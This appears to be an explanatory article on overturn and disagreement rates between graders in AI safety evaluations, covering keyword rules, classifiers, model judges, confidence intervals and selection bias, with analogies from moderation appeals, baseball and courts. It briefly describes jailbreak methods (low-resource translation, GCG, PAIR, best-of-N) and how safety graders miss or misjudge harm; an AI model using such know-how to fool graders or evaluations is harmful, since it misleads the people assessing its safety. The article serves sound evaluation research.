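# Measuring Disagreement Between Graders in AI Safety Evaluation with Overturn Rates

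## What it means for one grader to overturn another

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system produces harmful output. Testers send the system a set of requests, many of which it ought to refuse, and a grader marks each response safe or unsafe. The grader may be a person, a classifier (a model trained only to sort text into categories) or a model judge (a general-purpose language model with written grading instructions). Many evaluations grade the same response more than once, and sometimes a later grader can overturn the earlier verdict, meaning replace it with a different one. The overturn rate is the share of reviewed decisions that the later grader overturns.

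In red teaming, the practice of deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses, the published score is usually the attack success rate. This is the share of attempts to elicit harmful output that a grader counts as successful, so the score depends on the grader's verdicts. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, describe a model that answers a request for fake news with a headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and a note that the story is false. A rule that looks for refusal phrases finds none and counts the response as a successful attack. A classifier's verdict depends on whether its list of harms includes misinformation, and a model judge's verdict depends on what its instructions cover. A human reader may well decide that the response could not harm anyone.

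Evaluators grade twice mainly because good grading is expensive. *LLM judges on trial*, a post from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), attributes the move to model judges to the cost and slowness of human grading and the growing volume of evaluations. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used language models as reviewers when it searched its own evaluations for cheating, because it found reading every transcript by hand infeasible. But model judges have known faults. According to UK AISI, some studies find that they favour longer answers and output from their own model family. RAND, an American research institute, warns that they can depart from expert judgment, particularly in specialised scientific and safety-critical fields. Evaluators therefore commonly run a cheap grader over everything and a more expensive one over some of it, either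 to correct the cheap grader's verdicts or to find out how far to trust them.

### The usual layers

The cheapest layer of grading is a keyword rule. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) gives one in full. A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to do what it would normally refuse. The rule counts a response as a successful jailbreak if it is not a block or error message from the provider, contains none of 30 refusal phrases, and has at least ten characters. The rule is free and instant, which made it practical for about 215,000 responses. But it predictably counts a response as a refusal when it contains a refusal phrase and then complies, and it counts a refusal in unusual words as a success.

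A classifier assesses the content of a response instead of searching for particular phrases. Classifiers are the most common choice. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 39 used a classifier, 35 a model judge, 14 refusal matching and 13 human annotation, often in combination. A classifier's weakness is that its list of harms comes from its training. OpenAI's moderation classifier, for example, has no category for misinformation. When Wan and colleagues checked it against human labels, it missed 35 successful attacks, 23 of which were answers to misinformation requests.

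A model judge's criterion is written in a prompt that anyone can rewrite. The prompts in the reviewed papers ranged from a one-line request to rate harm from 1 to 5 to rubrics with many rules. Whoever runs the judge also has to choose the lowest score that counts as a successful attack. On one set of 1-to-5 scores, counting scores of 3 or higher gave an attack success rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

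These first three layers can give very different results. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks and graded the results with a keyword rule, a classifier and a model judge. One attack translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% by the keyword rule, 62.7% by the classifier and 2.7% by the model judge. When the researchers read 50 of the final responses, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which is not a refusal but doesn't help an attacker. Later layers are not always stricter, though. On a science-fiction role-play attack, the classifier found no successes and the model judge found 56 in 150.

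A panel puts several graders on the same response and combines their verdicts. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) studied chatbot replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, they define a jury as three or more model judges that decide yes-or-no questions by majority vote. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) applies the same rule to three classifiers, so a response is unsafe when at least two flag it. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, used a stricter rule with three automated evaluators, counting a success only when all three scores cleared a threshold. The evaluators scored how far a response complied, whether it addressed the attacker's goal, and how much of the expected harmful detail it contained. A panel can do worse than its best member. In the psychosis study, the best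 single judge matched the human consensus slightly more closely than the jury did.

Human experts usually grade only a sample. Timm and colleagues at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI had five of their own red-teamers label 600 jailbreak attempts. Experts' knowledge is also limited. Wan and colleagues noticed that an annotator who can program can tell whether code would work but may accept a fabricated claim about the history of an unfamiliar country.

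The last layer is the appeal, which happens only if someone requests it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents (models that act through software tools) to break their rules. Automated systems gave the first judgment, and experts from the government AI safety institutes were available to decide appeals that needed a detailed look. With $171,800 in prizes at stake, participants had the most reason to appeal when the automated system marked their attack a failure, so the appealed cases were probably far from a random sample.

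### Authority and comparison

The people who design an evaluation decide whether a later grader in this order has authority over an earlier one, and their decisions vary. In *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic-language safety benchmark, two AI evaluators label each prompt, and where they disagree, a human adjudicator assigns the label that enters the benchmark. The adjudicator has that authority, as do the experts who hear an appeal.

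*MobileWorldSafety* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a different arrangement for agents that operate a phone. A rule inspects the phone's state after each run and settles the clear cases, such as whether an email went to the attacker's address. A model judge decides the runs that the rule leaves open. The judge overturns nothing, because those runs have no earlier verdict. A human expert relabelled 76 of the judge's cases and agreed with the judge on 70. The other six are disagreements but not overturns, because the published attack success rates still use the judge's labels.

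Timm and colleagues let reviewers overturn human labels but not the verdicts of automated evaluators, which were used only for comparison. The evaluators and the human labellers disagreed on 84 of the 600 responses. Reviewers then graded those 84 afresh without seeing either earlier verdict (a blind review), and the new verdict replaced the human label wherever the two differed. Eighteen human labels changed and 66 stood.

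The overturn rate differs from the disagreement rate because an overturn requires a second grader whose verdict has authority over the first grader's. The disagreement rate is the share of all items on which two graders give different verdicts, whether or not either has authority.

### Two graders and 1,000 responses

Suppose two graders judge the same 1,000 responses, and the second has authority over the first. They agree that 10 responses are unsafe and 970 are safe. They disagree on the other 20, of which the first grader calls 10 unsafe and the second calls the other 10 unsafe.

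| | Second grader: unsafe | Second grader: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grader: unsafe | 10 (upheld unsafe) | 10 (overturned to safe) | 20 |
| First grader: safe | 10 (overturned to unsafe) | 970 (upheld safe) | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Ten responses lose an unsafe verdict in the review and ten others gain one. The number of unsafe verdicts stays at 20, even though 20 verdicts change. Anyone who saw only the attack success rate would think the second grader had agreed with the first throughout.

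*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) compared how a fixed rulebook and a panel of four model judges ruled on 378 player actions from an AI-refereed wargame, using the same dice rolls. The panel's rulings changed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but the number of passes changed by only 8 because 24 changes went in one direction and 16 in the other.

The counts in the table are invented, but the large agreed-safe cell and the small contested cells are realistic. Wan and colleagues compared a widely used classifier from the HarmBench benchmark with a human annotator on 1,040 responses. Both labeled 986 responses safe and 27 unsafe. The classifier alone labeled 6 unsafe, and the annotator alone labeled 21 unsafe. Neither had authority over the other in that study, so those 6 and 21 responses are disagreements rather than overturns.

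### Scoring a grader against a reference label

The 1,000-response table contains no information about who is right. To measure a grader's errors, evaluators need a reference label: a verdict that they treat as correct, usually from an expert or from the consensus of several people. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) provides a simple case. One author read 624 responses without access to the model judge's labels and found 366 harmful and 258 safe. Taking those labels as the truth for the moment, the judge's record looks like this:

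| | Truly unsafe | Truly safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: unsafe | 363 | 6 | 369 |
| Judge: safe | 3 | 252 | 255 |
| Total | 366 | 258 | 624 |

*Prevalence* is the true share of responses that are unsafe (366 of 624, or 58.7%). It does not depend on the grader. *Sensitivity*, which many papers call recall, is the share of truly unsafe responses that the grader calls unsafe (363 of 366, or 99.2%). *Specificity* is the share of truly safe responses that the grader calls safe (252 of 258, or 97.7%). *Precision* is the share of the grader's unsafe verdicts that are correct (363 of 369, or 98.4%). The six safe responses that the grader called unsafe are false positives, and the three unsafe responses that it called safe are false negatives.

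Precision depends heavily on prevalence. If the same judge, with the same sensitivity and specificity, graded 1,000 responses of which only 10 were unsafe, it would flag all or nearly all of those 10. It would also flag about 23 of the 990 safe ones (2.3%), so its precision would drop from 98% to about 30%. Well-defended models produce few unsafe responses, so a grader that looks excellent on a balanced test set can be wrong about most of the responses it flags from them.

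Graders also make different kinds of errors. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four graders on 596 responses, using the majority vote of three human annotators as the reference label. The HarmBench classifier had a sensitivity of 97.4% and a precision of 83.5%, so it caught nearly all the harmful responses, but about one in six of the responses it flagged were harmless. The other three graders were model judges, with precision between 81% and 94% but sensitivity from 6% to 65%. They were small open models given a short, untuned prompt, so their sensitivity is a poor guide to how a strong current model would perform.

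The reference label can itself be wrong. Wan and colleagues, whose labels came from a single annotator, call them "one explicit reference" and decline to treat them as ground truth. When reviewers corrected 18 human labels in the blind review by Timm and colleagues, the share of successful jailbreaks that the automated evaluators appeared to miss fell from 28.5% to 23.6%, even though the evaluators' verdicts had not changed.

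The central difficulty is that most overturns come without even an imperfect reference label, so an overturn shows that two verdicts differ but not which is wrong. If the second grader in the 1,000-response table is always right, the first raised ten false alarms and missed ten unsafe responses. If the first grader is always right, the second replaced 20 correct verdicts with wrong ones. If all 30 responses that either grader flagged are truly unsafe, each grader missed ten and neither raised a false alarm. The table is identical in all three cases. Nguyen and colleagues make this point about jailbreak graders. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, makes it about two of its own grading methods, and therefore used human annotators to settle the cases where the two differed. Justice Robert Jackson made a similar point about courts in the US Supreme Court case *Brown v. Allen* (1953).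 He wrote that "reversal by a higher court is not proof that justice is thereby better done", and that a court above the Supreme Court, if one existed, would reverse a good share of the Supreme Court's own reversals.

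## Calculating an overturn rate

The overturn rate is a simple fraction:

overturn rate = decisions that the second review changed ÷ decisions that it reviewed

Only reviewed decisions belong in the denominator, because nobody had the chance to change the rest. In the blind review by Timm and colleagues, 18 of the 84 human labels reviewed were changed, an overturn rate of 21%. Dividing by all 600 labels gives 3%, but that counts the 516 unreviewed labels as upheld.

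In the table above, the second grader reviewed all 1,000 responses and changed 20 of the first grader's verdicts, so the overall overturn rate is 2%, the same as the disagreement rate. The second grader overturned 10 of the first grader's 20 unsafe verdicts (50%) but only 10 of the 980 safe ones (about 1%).

### Direction and net change

About half of the first grader's unsafe verdicts were overturned, but almost none of its safe verdicts were, so the overall rate of 2% describes neither kind. The two rates also have different consequences, since the first bears on false alarms and the second on missed harm.

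A pooled rate also depends on which verdicts are reviewed. Suppose the second grader had reviewed all 20 unsafe verdicts but only 20 of the safe ones, picked at random. It would still overturn 10 unsafe verdicts, and most likely none of the safe ones, so the pooled rate would be about 25% instead of 2%, even though the graders and responses are the same. The separate rates for unsafe and safe verdicts would stay the same, apart from sampling noise.

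A pooled agreement rate can hide a large difference between the overturn rates for success and failure verdicts. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents that load add-on skills, used two model judges and had humans check equal numbers of judged successes and judged failures for each. The humans agreed with the first judge on 94% of cases and with the second on 98%. Every disagreement was over an attack that the judge had wrongly marked as successful. Since half of each sample consisted of judged successes, the humans overturned about 12% of the first judge's success verdicts and 4% of the second's, but none of the failure verdicts.

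Two larger checks show the same lopsided pattern. *SARSteer* (2025), which tests a safeguard for models that take audio input, had annotators label 500 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), which studies agents that keep a memory of earlier tasks, had a human annotator check the judge on 855 responses the agents gave without using that memory. Both studies kept the judge's verdicts in their published scores, so the table gives the changes reviewers would have made if they could overrule the judge.

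| | Unsafe verdicts changed | Safe verdicts changed | Net change in unsafe verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-response example | 10 of 20 (50%) | 10 of 980 (1.0%) | 0 |
| *SARSteer* | 43 of 226 (19%) | 3 of 274 (1.1%) | −40 |
| *Remembering More, Risking More* | 35 of 114 (31%) | 4 of 741 (0.5%) | −31 |

The net change is the number of verdicts overturned to unsafe minus the number overturned to safe. It measures how far the review moves the safety score. In the invented example, 20 verdicts changed but the net change is zero. In *SARSteer*, 43 of the 46 changes were to safe and three were to unsafe, so the number of unsafe verdicts fell by 40. The paper concludes that its published attack success rates are upper bounds. That is reasonable if the annotators were right, but the paper also calls the judge's bias "strictly one-sided", which overlooks the three changes to unsafe.

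Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) describe a similar cancellation in *JudgeSense*, which studies whether model judges keep their verdicts after the instructions are reworded. A judge's accuracy score can stay the same if as many verdicts flip from right to wrong as from wrong to right. It is safest to publish all four counts (upheld and overturned, for each original verdict), since readers can calculate every rate from them.

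### Response, test run or whole model

A single attack attempt can produce many responses, and evaluators often call the attempt a success if the grader flags any one of them. If the grader flags one of ten responses and the reviewer overturns that flag, only one of the ten response verdicts changes, but the attempt's verdict changes too. If the grader had flagged three responses, overturning one would not have changed the attempt's verdict.

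Small error rates per response can therefore become large ones per run. If a grader wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, Nguyen and colleagues give the chance of at least one false success in *K* responses as 1 − (1 − *f*)^*K*. With *f* at 1% and *K* at 90, the chance is about 60%. If none of the responses were harmful, a perfect reviewer would change 1% of the response verdicts and 60% of the run verdicts. This matters when comparing attacks because an apparent rise in success may come from exploiting the grader's false positives, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) argues.

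Combining verdicts can also raise the overturn rate. *Remembering More, Risking More* compared pairs of responses, one given without memory and one with it, to see whether memory had caused a violation. The human annotator rejected 31% of the judge's unsafe verdicts on responses without memory and 39% on responses with memory. The annotator rejected 80 of the 161 combined verdicts that memory had caused a violation, or 50%.

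Overturned verdicts matter to a whole-model result only if they change the conclusion. If a developer required an attack success rate below 3%, the model in the 1,000-response table would pass both before and after the review, despite its 20 overturned verdicts. For a model close to the limit, a single overturned verdict could turn a pass into a fail.

The numerator and denominator must use the same unit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. The card reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts, but the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. Four out of 328 is a valid rate per prompt, but four out of 1,640 would not be a valid rate per response, because the card did not report how many responses were harmful.

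Evaluators can't assume that an overturn rate calculated for one unit, such as individual grading criteria, holds for another, such as whole submissions. *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks for AI agents, compared a model judge with human reviewers on individual criteria, and the two agreed on 89.9% of them. Each submission has to meet several criteria, but *ShellBench* had no independent human verdicts on whole submissions, so the share whose result would change under human review is unknown.

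### Scores that move without crossing the line

On a graded scale, a review can change a score without changing the verdict. Suppose a reviewer lowers a score from 5 to 4 out of 5. The verdict stays the same if scores of 3 or more count as successful attacks, but it is overturned if only a 5 counts. Evaluators should set the threshold before they count overturns, and it helps to report both the share of scores that changed and the share that crossed the threshold.

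The gap between those two shares can be wide. Bellibatlu and colleagues had judges rate the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5 and found that rewording the instructions often changed the rating, usually by a single point. When they reduced the scale to two categories, with 4 and 5 grouped together, 58.6% of the effect disappeared. They also warn that a yes-or-no format can hide real changes, such as a judge going from a confident yes to a hesitant one.

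When graders use named categories, the number of overturns also depends on which categories are counted as the same. In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), the author labelled 11 outputs as partial successes at a task, and a model judge labelled 10 of those as full successes. If the judge's label is the first decision and the author's is the review, all ten are overturns when partial success is counted separately from full success, and none are when both count as success.

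Some researchers give partial credit instead. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) had annotators score their agreement with 60 judge verdicts as 1, 0.5 or 0. These scores separate partial from complete disagreement, but averaging them hides the difference, because three complete disagreements or six partial ones would each give 95% agreement.

### Abstentions and invalid outputs

Sometimes the second grader gives no usable verdict. A person may answer "uncertain", and a model judge may refuse to grade the text or return a malformed answer that the software cannot read. Bellibatlu and colleagues remove refusals from the denominator, because the judge never made a decision, but count malformed answers as disagreements, because the judge did complete an answer. In one test, 1,000 calls to a Claude Sonnet model produced 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 malformed answers. Counting the refusals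 as format errors would give an error rate of 41.7%, while excluding them gives 22.4%.

Counting malformed answers as disagreements makes sense in a study of consistency, but less so in an overturn rate, because an unreadable answer is not a decision to replace the earlier verdict. The simplest course is to leave such cases out of the rate and report how many there were. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) left out two "uncertain" ratings, reporting that its annotators agreed on 182 of 183 responses after reading 185. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applied a stricter rule, counting any unreadable judgment as a safety failure. It reported no unreadable judgments among 72,620, so the rule did not affect the results.

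Leaving out many cases is risky because graders tend to abstain on particular kinds of material. The text that Sonnet refused to grade, for example, was medical. Bounds show how much the missing verdicts could change the overturn rate. Suppose a reviewer takes 20 unsafe verdicts, overturns 8, upholds 8 and abstains on 4. The overturn rate among completed reviews is 8 of 16, or 50%. Counting all four abstentions as upheld gives 8 of 20, or 40%, and counting them all as overturned gives 12 of 20, or 60%. *ShellBench* obtained a reference label for 278 of 290 sampled decisions. The judge disagreed with about 10% of those labels, and the 12 missing ones could put the rate anywhere from 10% to 14%.

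### Decisions by default

Missing reviews distort an overturn rate far more when a rule counts them as overturns. The clearest public figures come from social media content moderation, not AI safety evaluation, and they are useful here because the organisation publishes its counts.

Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body, certified under the European Union's Digital Services Act, that hears complaints about decisions by Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and other platforms. Its staff ask the platform for the disputed content and check whether the decision followed the platform's rules. If the platform doesn't send the content within 30 days, the Centre may decide in the user's favor by default. The Centre's rulings are not binding, so a platform may keep a decision that the Centre "overturns".

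Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026 lists 1,193 decisions upheld after review, 1,714 overturned after review and 7,378 decided by default. The overturn rate depends almost entirely on whether and how one counts the default decisions.

| Treatment of defaults | Calculation | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 1,714 of 2,907 | 59% |
| Counted as overturned | 9,092 of 10,285 | 88% |
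| Counted as upheld | 1,714 of 10,285 | 17% |

The 59% is the share of reviewed decisions that the Centre's experts judged wrong. The 88% is the share of all decisions that favored the user, which may interest users but is a weak measure of moderation quality. If the Centre had been able to review every case, the overturn rate could have been anywhere between 17% and 88%.

The missing cases may not resemble the reviewed ones. Most defaults concerned suspended accounts, for which platforms rarely sent any content. The Centre reviewed fewer than 150 suspensions and overturned 35% of them, compared with 52% of reviewed decisions to remove content and 63% of reviewed decisions to leave it up.

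Appeals Centre Europe has changed which overturn rate it puts first. Its *Transparency Report* for November 2024 to August 2025 led with 77%, which included defaults, and the later report led with 59%, which did not. The rate rose between the two reports, from about 52% to 59% without defaults and from 77% to 88% with them, even though the headline figure fell. The periods the reports cover partly overlap.

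These figures cover only decisions that someone chose to challenge. Davies, in *Racist comments, antisemitic videos, AI deepfakes*, reported the Centre's 70% overturn rate for hate speech left online as a sign that platforms systematically fail to enforce their policies. But that rate applies to about 1,400 disputed posts, and the rate among all posts that users report could be much lower.

AI evaluators can create the same problem in their own software. If a program replaces the first verdict with "unsafe" whenever the second grader times out, every timeout on a safe verdict looks like an overturn, so these cases need a separate count.

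### How precise is the rate?

An overturn rate of 50% based on 20 verdicts is a rough estimate. A 95% confidence interval gives a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. For proportions, the Wilson interval is a good default. With *x* overturns among *n* reviewed verdicts, and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

centre = (*x* + *z*²/2) ÷ (*n* + *z*²)

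half-width = *z* × √(*x*(*n* − *x*)/*n* + *z*²/4) ÷ (*n* + *z*²)

For the 10 overturns among 20 unsafe verdicts, the centre is 50% and the half-width is 20 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 30% to 70%. For the 10 overturns among 980 safe verdicts, it runs from 0.6% to 1.9%. In each case, *n* is the number of verdicts of that kind, not the 1,000 responses in the evaluation. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (Anglin, 2026) makes the same point about sensitivity and precision, whose denominators are also smaller than the full sample.

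This means evaluators need many responses for a precise estimate when unsafe verdicts are rare. Narrowing the interval around a 50% overturn rate to 10 percentage points on either side requires reviewing about 93 unsafe verdicts. If the first grader flags 2% of responses as unsafe, evaluators need roughly 4,650 responses to find that many.

The textbook alternative, the Wald interval, is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It works badly for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated thousands of small evaluations and found that nominal 95% Wald intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. When there are no overturns, the Wald interval shrinks to a single point at 0%, which wrongly implies that the true rate is certain to be zero. The Wilson interval for 0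 overturns out of 20 is 0% to 16%.

Intervals also show how uncertain a comparison between directions is. Timm and colleagues reviewed 84 disputed labels and reversed 16 of the 74 marking an attack as successful (22%) and 2 of the 10 marking it as a failure (20%). The Wilson interval is 14% to 32% for the successes and 6% to 51% for the failures, so the true rates could be far apart even though the observed rates are close.

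A narrow interval accounts only for chance in the sample. For the Appeals Centre's 2,907 reviewed cases, the formula gives an interval of 57% to 61%, but this doesn't show how the 7,378 defaults would have been decided if they had been reviewed.

### Repeated responses to one prompt

The Wilson formula assumes that verdicts are independent. Evaluators often break this assumption by sampling several responses to the same prompt. A grader that misjudges one response will probably misjudge similar responses for the same reason, and the reviewer will then overturn all of those verdicts. Twenty flagged responses therefore carry less information if they come from four prompts than if they come from twenty.

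Statisticians call each group of related items a cluster. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) defines a cluster as a prompt, its paraphrases, and every response to any of them. A standard correction divides the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average number of items per cluster and ρ measures how alike the items in a cluster are. If overturns are independent, ρ is 0 and the sample size stays the same. If the verdicts in each cluster are either all upheld or all overturned, ρ is 1 and each cluster counts as one observation.

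Suppose the 20 unsafe verdicts come from four prompts with five responses each, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 3, so the 20 verdicts carry about as much information as 6.7 independent ones, and the Wilson interval widens from 30–70% to 20–80%. Anglin found in simulations that accurate intervals also need an adjustment for the number of clusters. With four prompts, that adjustment widens the interval to about 11–89%. Kaur regards the reduced sample size as an approximation and prefers to model the correlation directly.

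The cluster bootstrap does not require an estimate of ρ. The analyst draws prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the verdicts for each, and calculates the overturn rate. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) resampled its 162 tasks 10,000 times, keeping each task's runs together.

The effect of clustering varies widely. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models reason in strategic games, the bootstrap intervals were typically about four times as wide as the Wilson intervals for the same trials. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that clustering tripled the standard error on one reading test and raised it by only 10% on another. When Bellibatlu and colleagues regrouped their items by source document,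 their intervals barely changed.

None of these corrections can make up for having very few prompts. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors also gave unreliable intervals in small samples, for which they recommend Bayesian methods. Collecting more responses to the same four prompts helps little, because if ρ is 0.5, even an unlimited number of responses would provide only as much information as eight independent verdicts.

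## Allowing for which decisions get reviewed

An overturn rate describes only the decisions that somebody reviewed, and those are rarely a random sample. People appeal the decisions they think are wrong, and experts check the responses a classifier has flagged. If wrong decisions are more likely than right ones to reach a reviewer, the overturn rate will be higher than the error rate across all decisions, sometimes many times higher.

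Suppose a grader makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 of them wrong, an error rate of 5%. The people affected appeal 40% of the wrong decisions and 2% of the right ones, so the reviewer hears appeals of 20 wrong decisions and 19 right ones. A perfect reviewer overturns the 20 and upholds the 19, for an overturn rate of 51%. If appealing becomes easier, and people appeal 6% of the right decisions but still 40% of the wrong ones, the reviewer hears 77 appeals and again overturns 20. The overturn rate drops to 26%, although the grader made the same errors.

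| Share of wrong decisions appealed | Share of right decisions appealed | Overturned | Overturn rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2% | 20 of 39 | 51% | 5% |
| 40% | 6% | 20 of 77 | 26% | 5% |
| 40% | 40% | 20 of 400 | 5% | 5% |

With a perfect reviewer, the relationship is

overturned ÷ upheld = (wrong ÷ right) × (*a* ÷ *b*)

where *a* is the share of wrong decisions that reach review and *b* is the share of right ones. In the top row of the table, *a* is 20 times *b*. The two rates match only when *a* equals *b*, as in the bottom row. An overturn rate of 51% therefore fits an error rate of 51% if people appeal at random, 5% if they are 20 times as likely to appeal a wrong decision, and 1% if they are 100 times as likely. Evaluators usually can't calculate *a* or *b*, because they don't know how many of the unreviewed decisions were wrong. Without any assumption about the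 appeals, 20 overturns in 39 reviews show only that the grader made somewhere between 20 and 981 errors in 1,000 decisions.

### Baseball's challenged calls

Professional baseball is an unusually good test of this because cameras measure unchallenged decisions as well as challenged ones. When a batter doesn't swing at a pitch, the umpire calls it a strike if it crossed the strike zone, an area above home plate, and a ball if it missed. In 2026 Major League Baseball began to let players challenge these calls through the Automated Ball-Strike system (ABS). Under the rules given in Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard*, the batter, pitcher or catcher may challenge a call, and the camera measurement then decides it. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps a challenge that succeeds, but after two failures it can't challenge again unless the game goes to extra innings.

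Players made 10,557 challenges in the first regular season, and 5,686 of them (54%) succeeded, according to KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*. Umpires' error rate across all called pitches is much lower. FanSided's *How accurate are the World Series umpires?* (2026) covers the seven umpires picked to work behind home plate in the championship. They got between 93% and 94.5% of all called pitches right, although between 48% and 60% of their challenged calls were overturned.

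The two figures are compatible because players challenge so few calls. Three weeks into the season, CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors* reported that players had challenged 2.6% of ball and strike calls. We can use these numbers to estimate roughly how well players choose which calls to challenge. Out of 1,000 calls, an umpire gets about 60 wrong. Players challenge 26 calls and win 14, so the other 46 wrong calls stand. Players therefore challenge about 23% of the wrong calls and 1.3% of the right ones, which makes them about 18 times as likely to challenge a wrong call as a right one. This estimate combines the accuracy of seven umpires with an early figure for the whole league, so only its order of magnitude is reliable.

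The overturn rate also depends on what a challenge costs. Baseball Savant's *ABS Metrics Documentation* has a formula for how sure a player should be before challenging:

confidence needed = 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + runs gained if the challenge succeeds)

The formula effectively treats a lost challenge as a loss of 0.2 runs. If a successful challenge would gain 0.3 runs, a player needs to be only 40% sure that the call was wrong. If it would gain 0.05 runs, the player should be 80% sure. When a lost challenge costs fewer runs or a successful one gains more, players challenge more doubtful calls, and the overturn rate falls.

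This happened late in games. KSL reports that over the season players won 61% of challenges in the first three innings and 40% in the ninth, when there are usually no later innings to save a challenge for. Figures up to mid-June in Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* fit that explanation. In the ninth inning, teams with one challenge left won 46% of the time, while teams with two left, and so one to spare, won 36%. This gap is not evidence that umpires are more accurate when the opposing team has an extra challenge.

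Splitting the overturn rate by direction solves the pooling problem described in the previous section, but it does not remove the effect of selection. Catchers, who challenge balls, won 59% of their challenges, while batters, who challenge strikes, won 49%. Umpires may be worse at calling balls, but the Los Angeles Times' *Dodgers, Angels receive surprising report cards* (2026) offers a simpler explanation. Catchers may be better at picking which calls to challenge because they watch the pitch from directly behind the plate, while batters stand to the side. Some players also rarely challenge calls. Yandy Díaz of Tampa Bay came to bat 686 times without making a challenge, so the overturn rate omits any strikes that umpires wrongly called against him.

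Overturn rates are a poor way to compare individual graders for the same reason. FanSided ranked 75 umpires by overturn rate and found it hard to understand why Dan Bellino, overturned on 85 of 142 challenges (60%), had earned a World Series place. Nic Lentz had the lowest overturn rate of the seven World Series umpires, at 72 of 149 (48%). But the seven umpires' accuracy on called pitches differed by at most 1.5 percentage points, and ranking them by accuracy gives a different order. The samples are also small, and the Wilson intervals for the overturn rates of Bellino (52% to 68%) and Lentz (40% to 56%) overlap.

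### Courts and exam marks

In baseball the players decide what gets reviewed, but the US Supreme Court picks nearly all of its own cases from thousands of requests. Kastellec and Lax (2008), in *Case Selection and the Study of Judicial Politics*, point out that the Supreme Court reversed about 60% of the cases it heard in the 20th century, while the federal appeals courts, one level below, reversed about 30% in their published decisions. They think the more likely reason is that the justices choose cases in order to reverse them, while appeals courts have to hear many routine ones, though the justices might instead be more willing to reverse. Selection also starts before the Court chooses, because the parties must fail to settle, the loser must pay for an appeal, and the loser of the appeal must pay to ask the Supreme Court for a hearing.

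Case selection can also distort predictions, learned from the reviewed cases, of how the reviewer would have decided the rest. An earlier study by Klein and Hume used the Supreme Court's decisions on police searches to predict how the justices would have ruled on cases they never heard, and counted a lower court as noncompliant if its ruling differed from the prediction. About 21% of rulings were noncompliant by this measure. Kastellec and Lax found that in 42% of these noncompliant rulings, the lower-court judges had apparently defied the Supreme Court in order to rule against their own political leanings. No theory of how judges behave predicts that, and Kastellec and Lax attribute it mainly to case selection distorting the predictions.

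They also ran simulations in which they fixed the Supreme Court's true preferences, had it select cases in various ways, and then tried to recover the preferences from the selected cases. The bias in the recovered preferences ranged from moderate to severe. An AI evaluator who trains a model on reviewed responses and uses it to estimate the errors among unreviewed ones risks similar bias.

Aytutuldu, Yol and Akgul (2025), in *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education*, describe a programming course at a Turkish university in autumn 2024 in which language models marked more than 850 exam and quiz submissions. Students made 185 appeals, and 137 of them (74%) changed a grade. The researchers take this as a sign that the grading needs more work, which may be true, but the 74% covers only appealed grades, so it is not the share of all grades that were wrong.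 If each appeal concerned a different submission, the changed grades amount to about 16% of all submissions.

Even 16% is hard to interpret. Students have little reason to appeal a mark that is too high, so appeals mostly test for marks that are too low. The reviewer was also a language model, which received the original evaluation and the student's objection along with the answer. Some marks may therefore have changed because the objection was persuasive, or because the model tends to accept objections, rather than because the original mark was wrong.

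### An audit of flagged responses only

AI safety evaluators create a selection problem when they ask people to check only the responses that a first judge called harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* is a large audit of this kind, and its results are easy to misread.

The researchers took 100 harmful requests at random from the HarmBench benchmark and put them to four open models, the smallest with 1 billion parameters and the largest with 32 billion. They used five methods of attack:

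- sending the plain request repeatedly
- adding a string of characters optimised to make the model comply (a method called GCG)
- a version of GCG that uses a judge's scores to guide the optimisation
- having a second model rewrite the request after each failure (PAIR)
- trying up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of the request and keeping the response most likely to be harmful (best-of-N)

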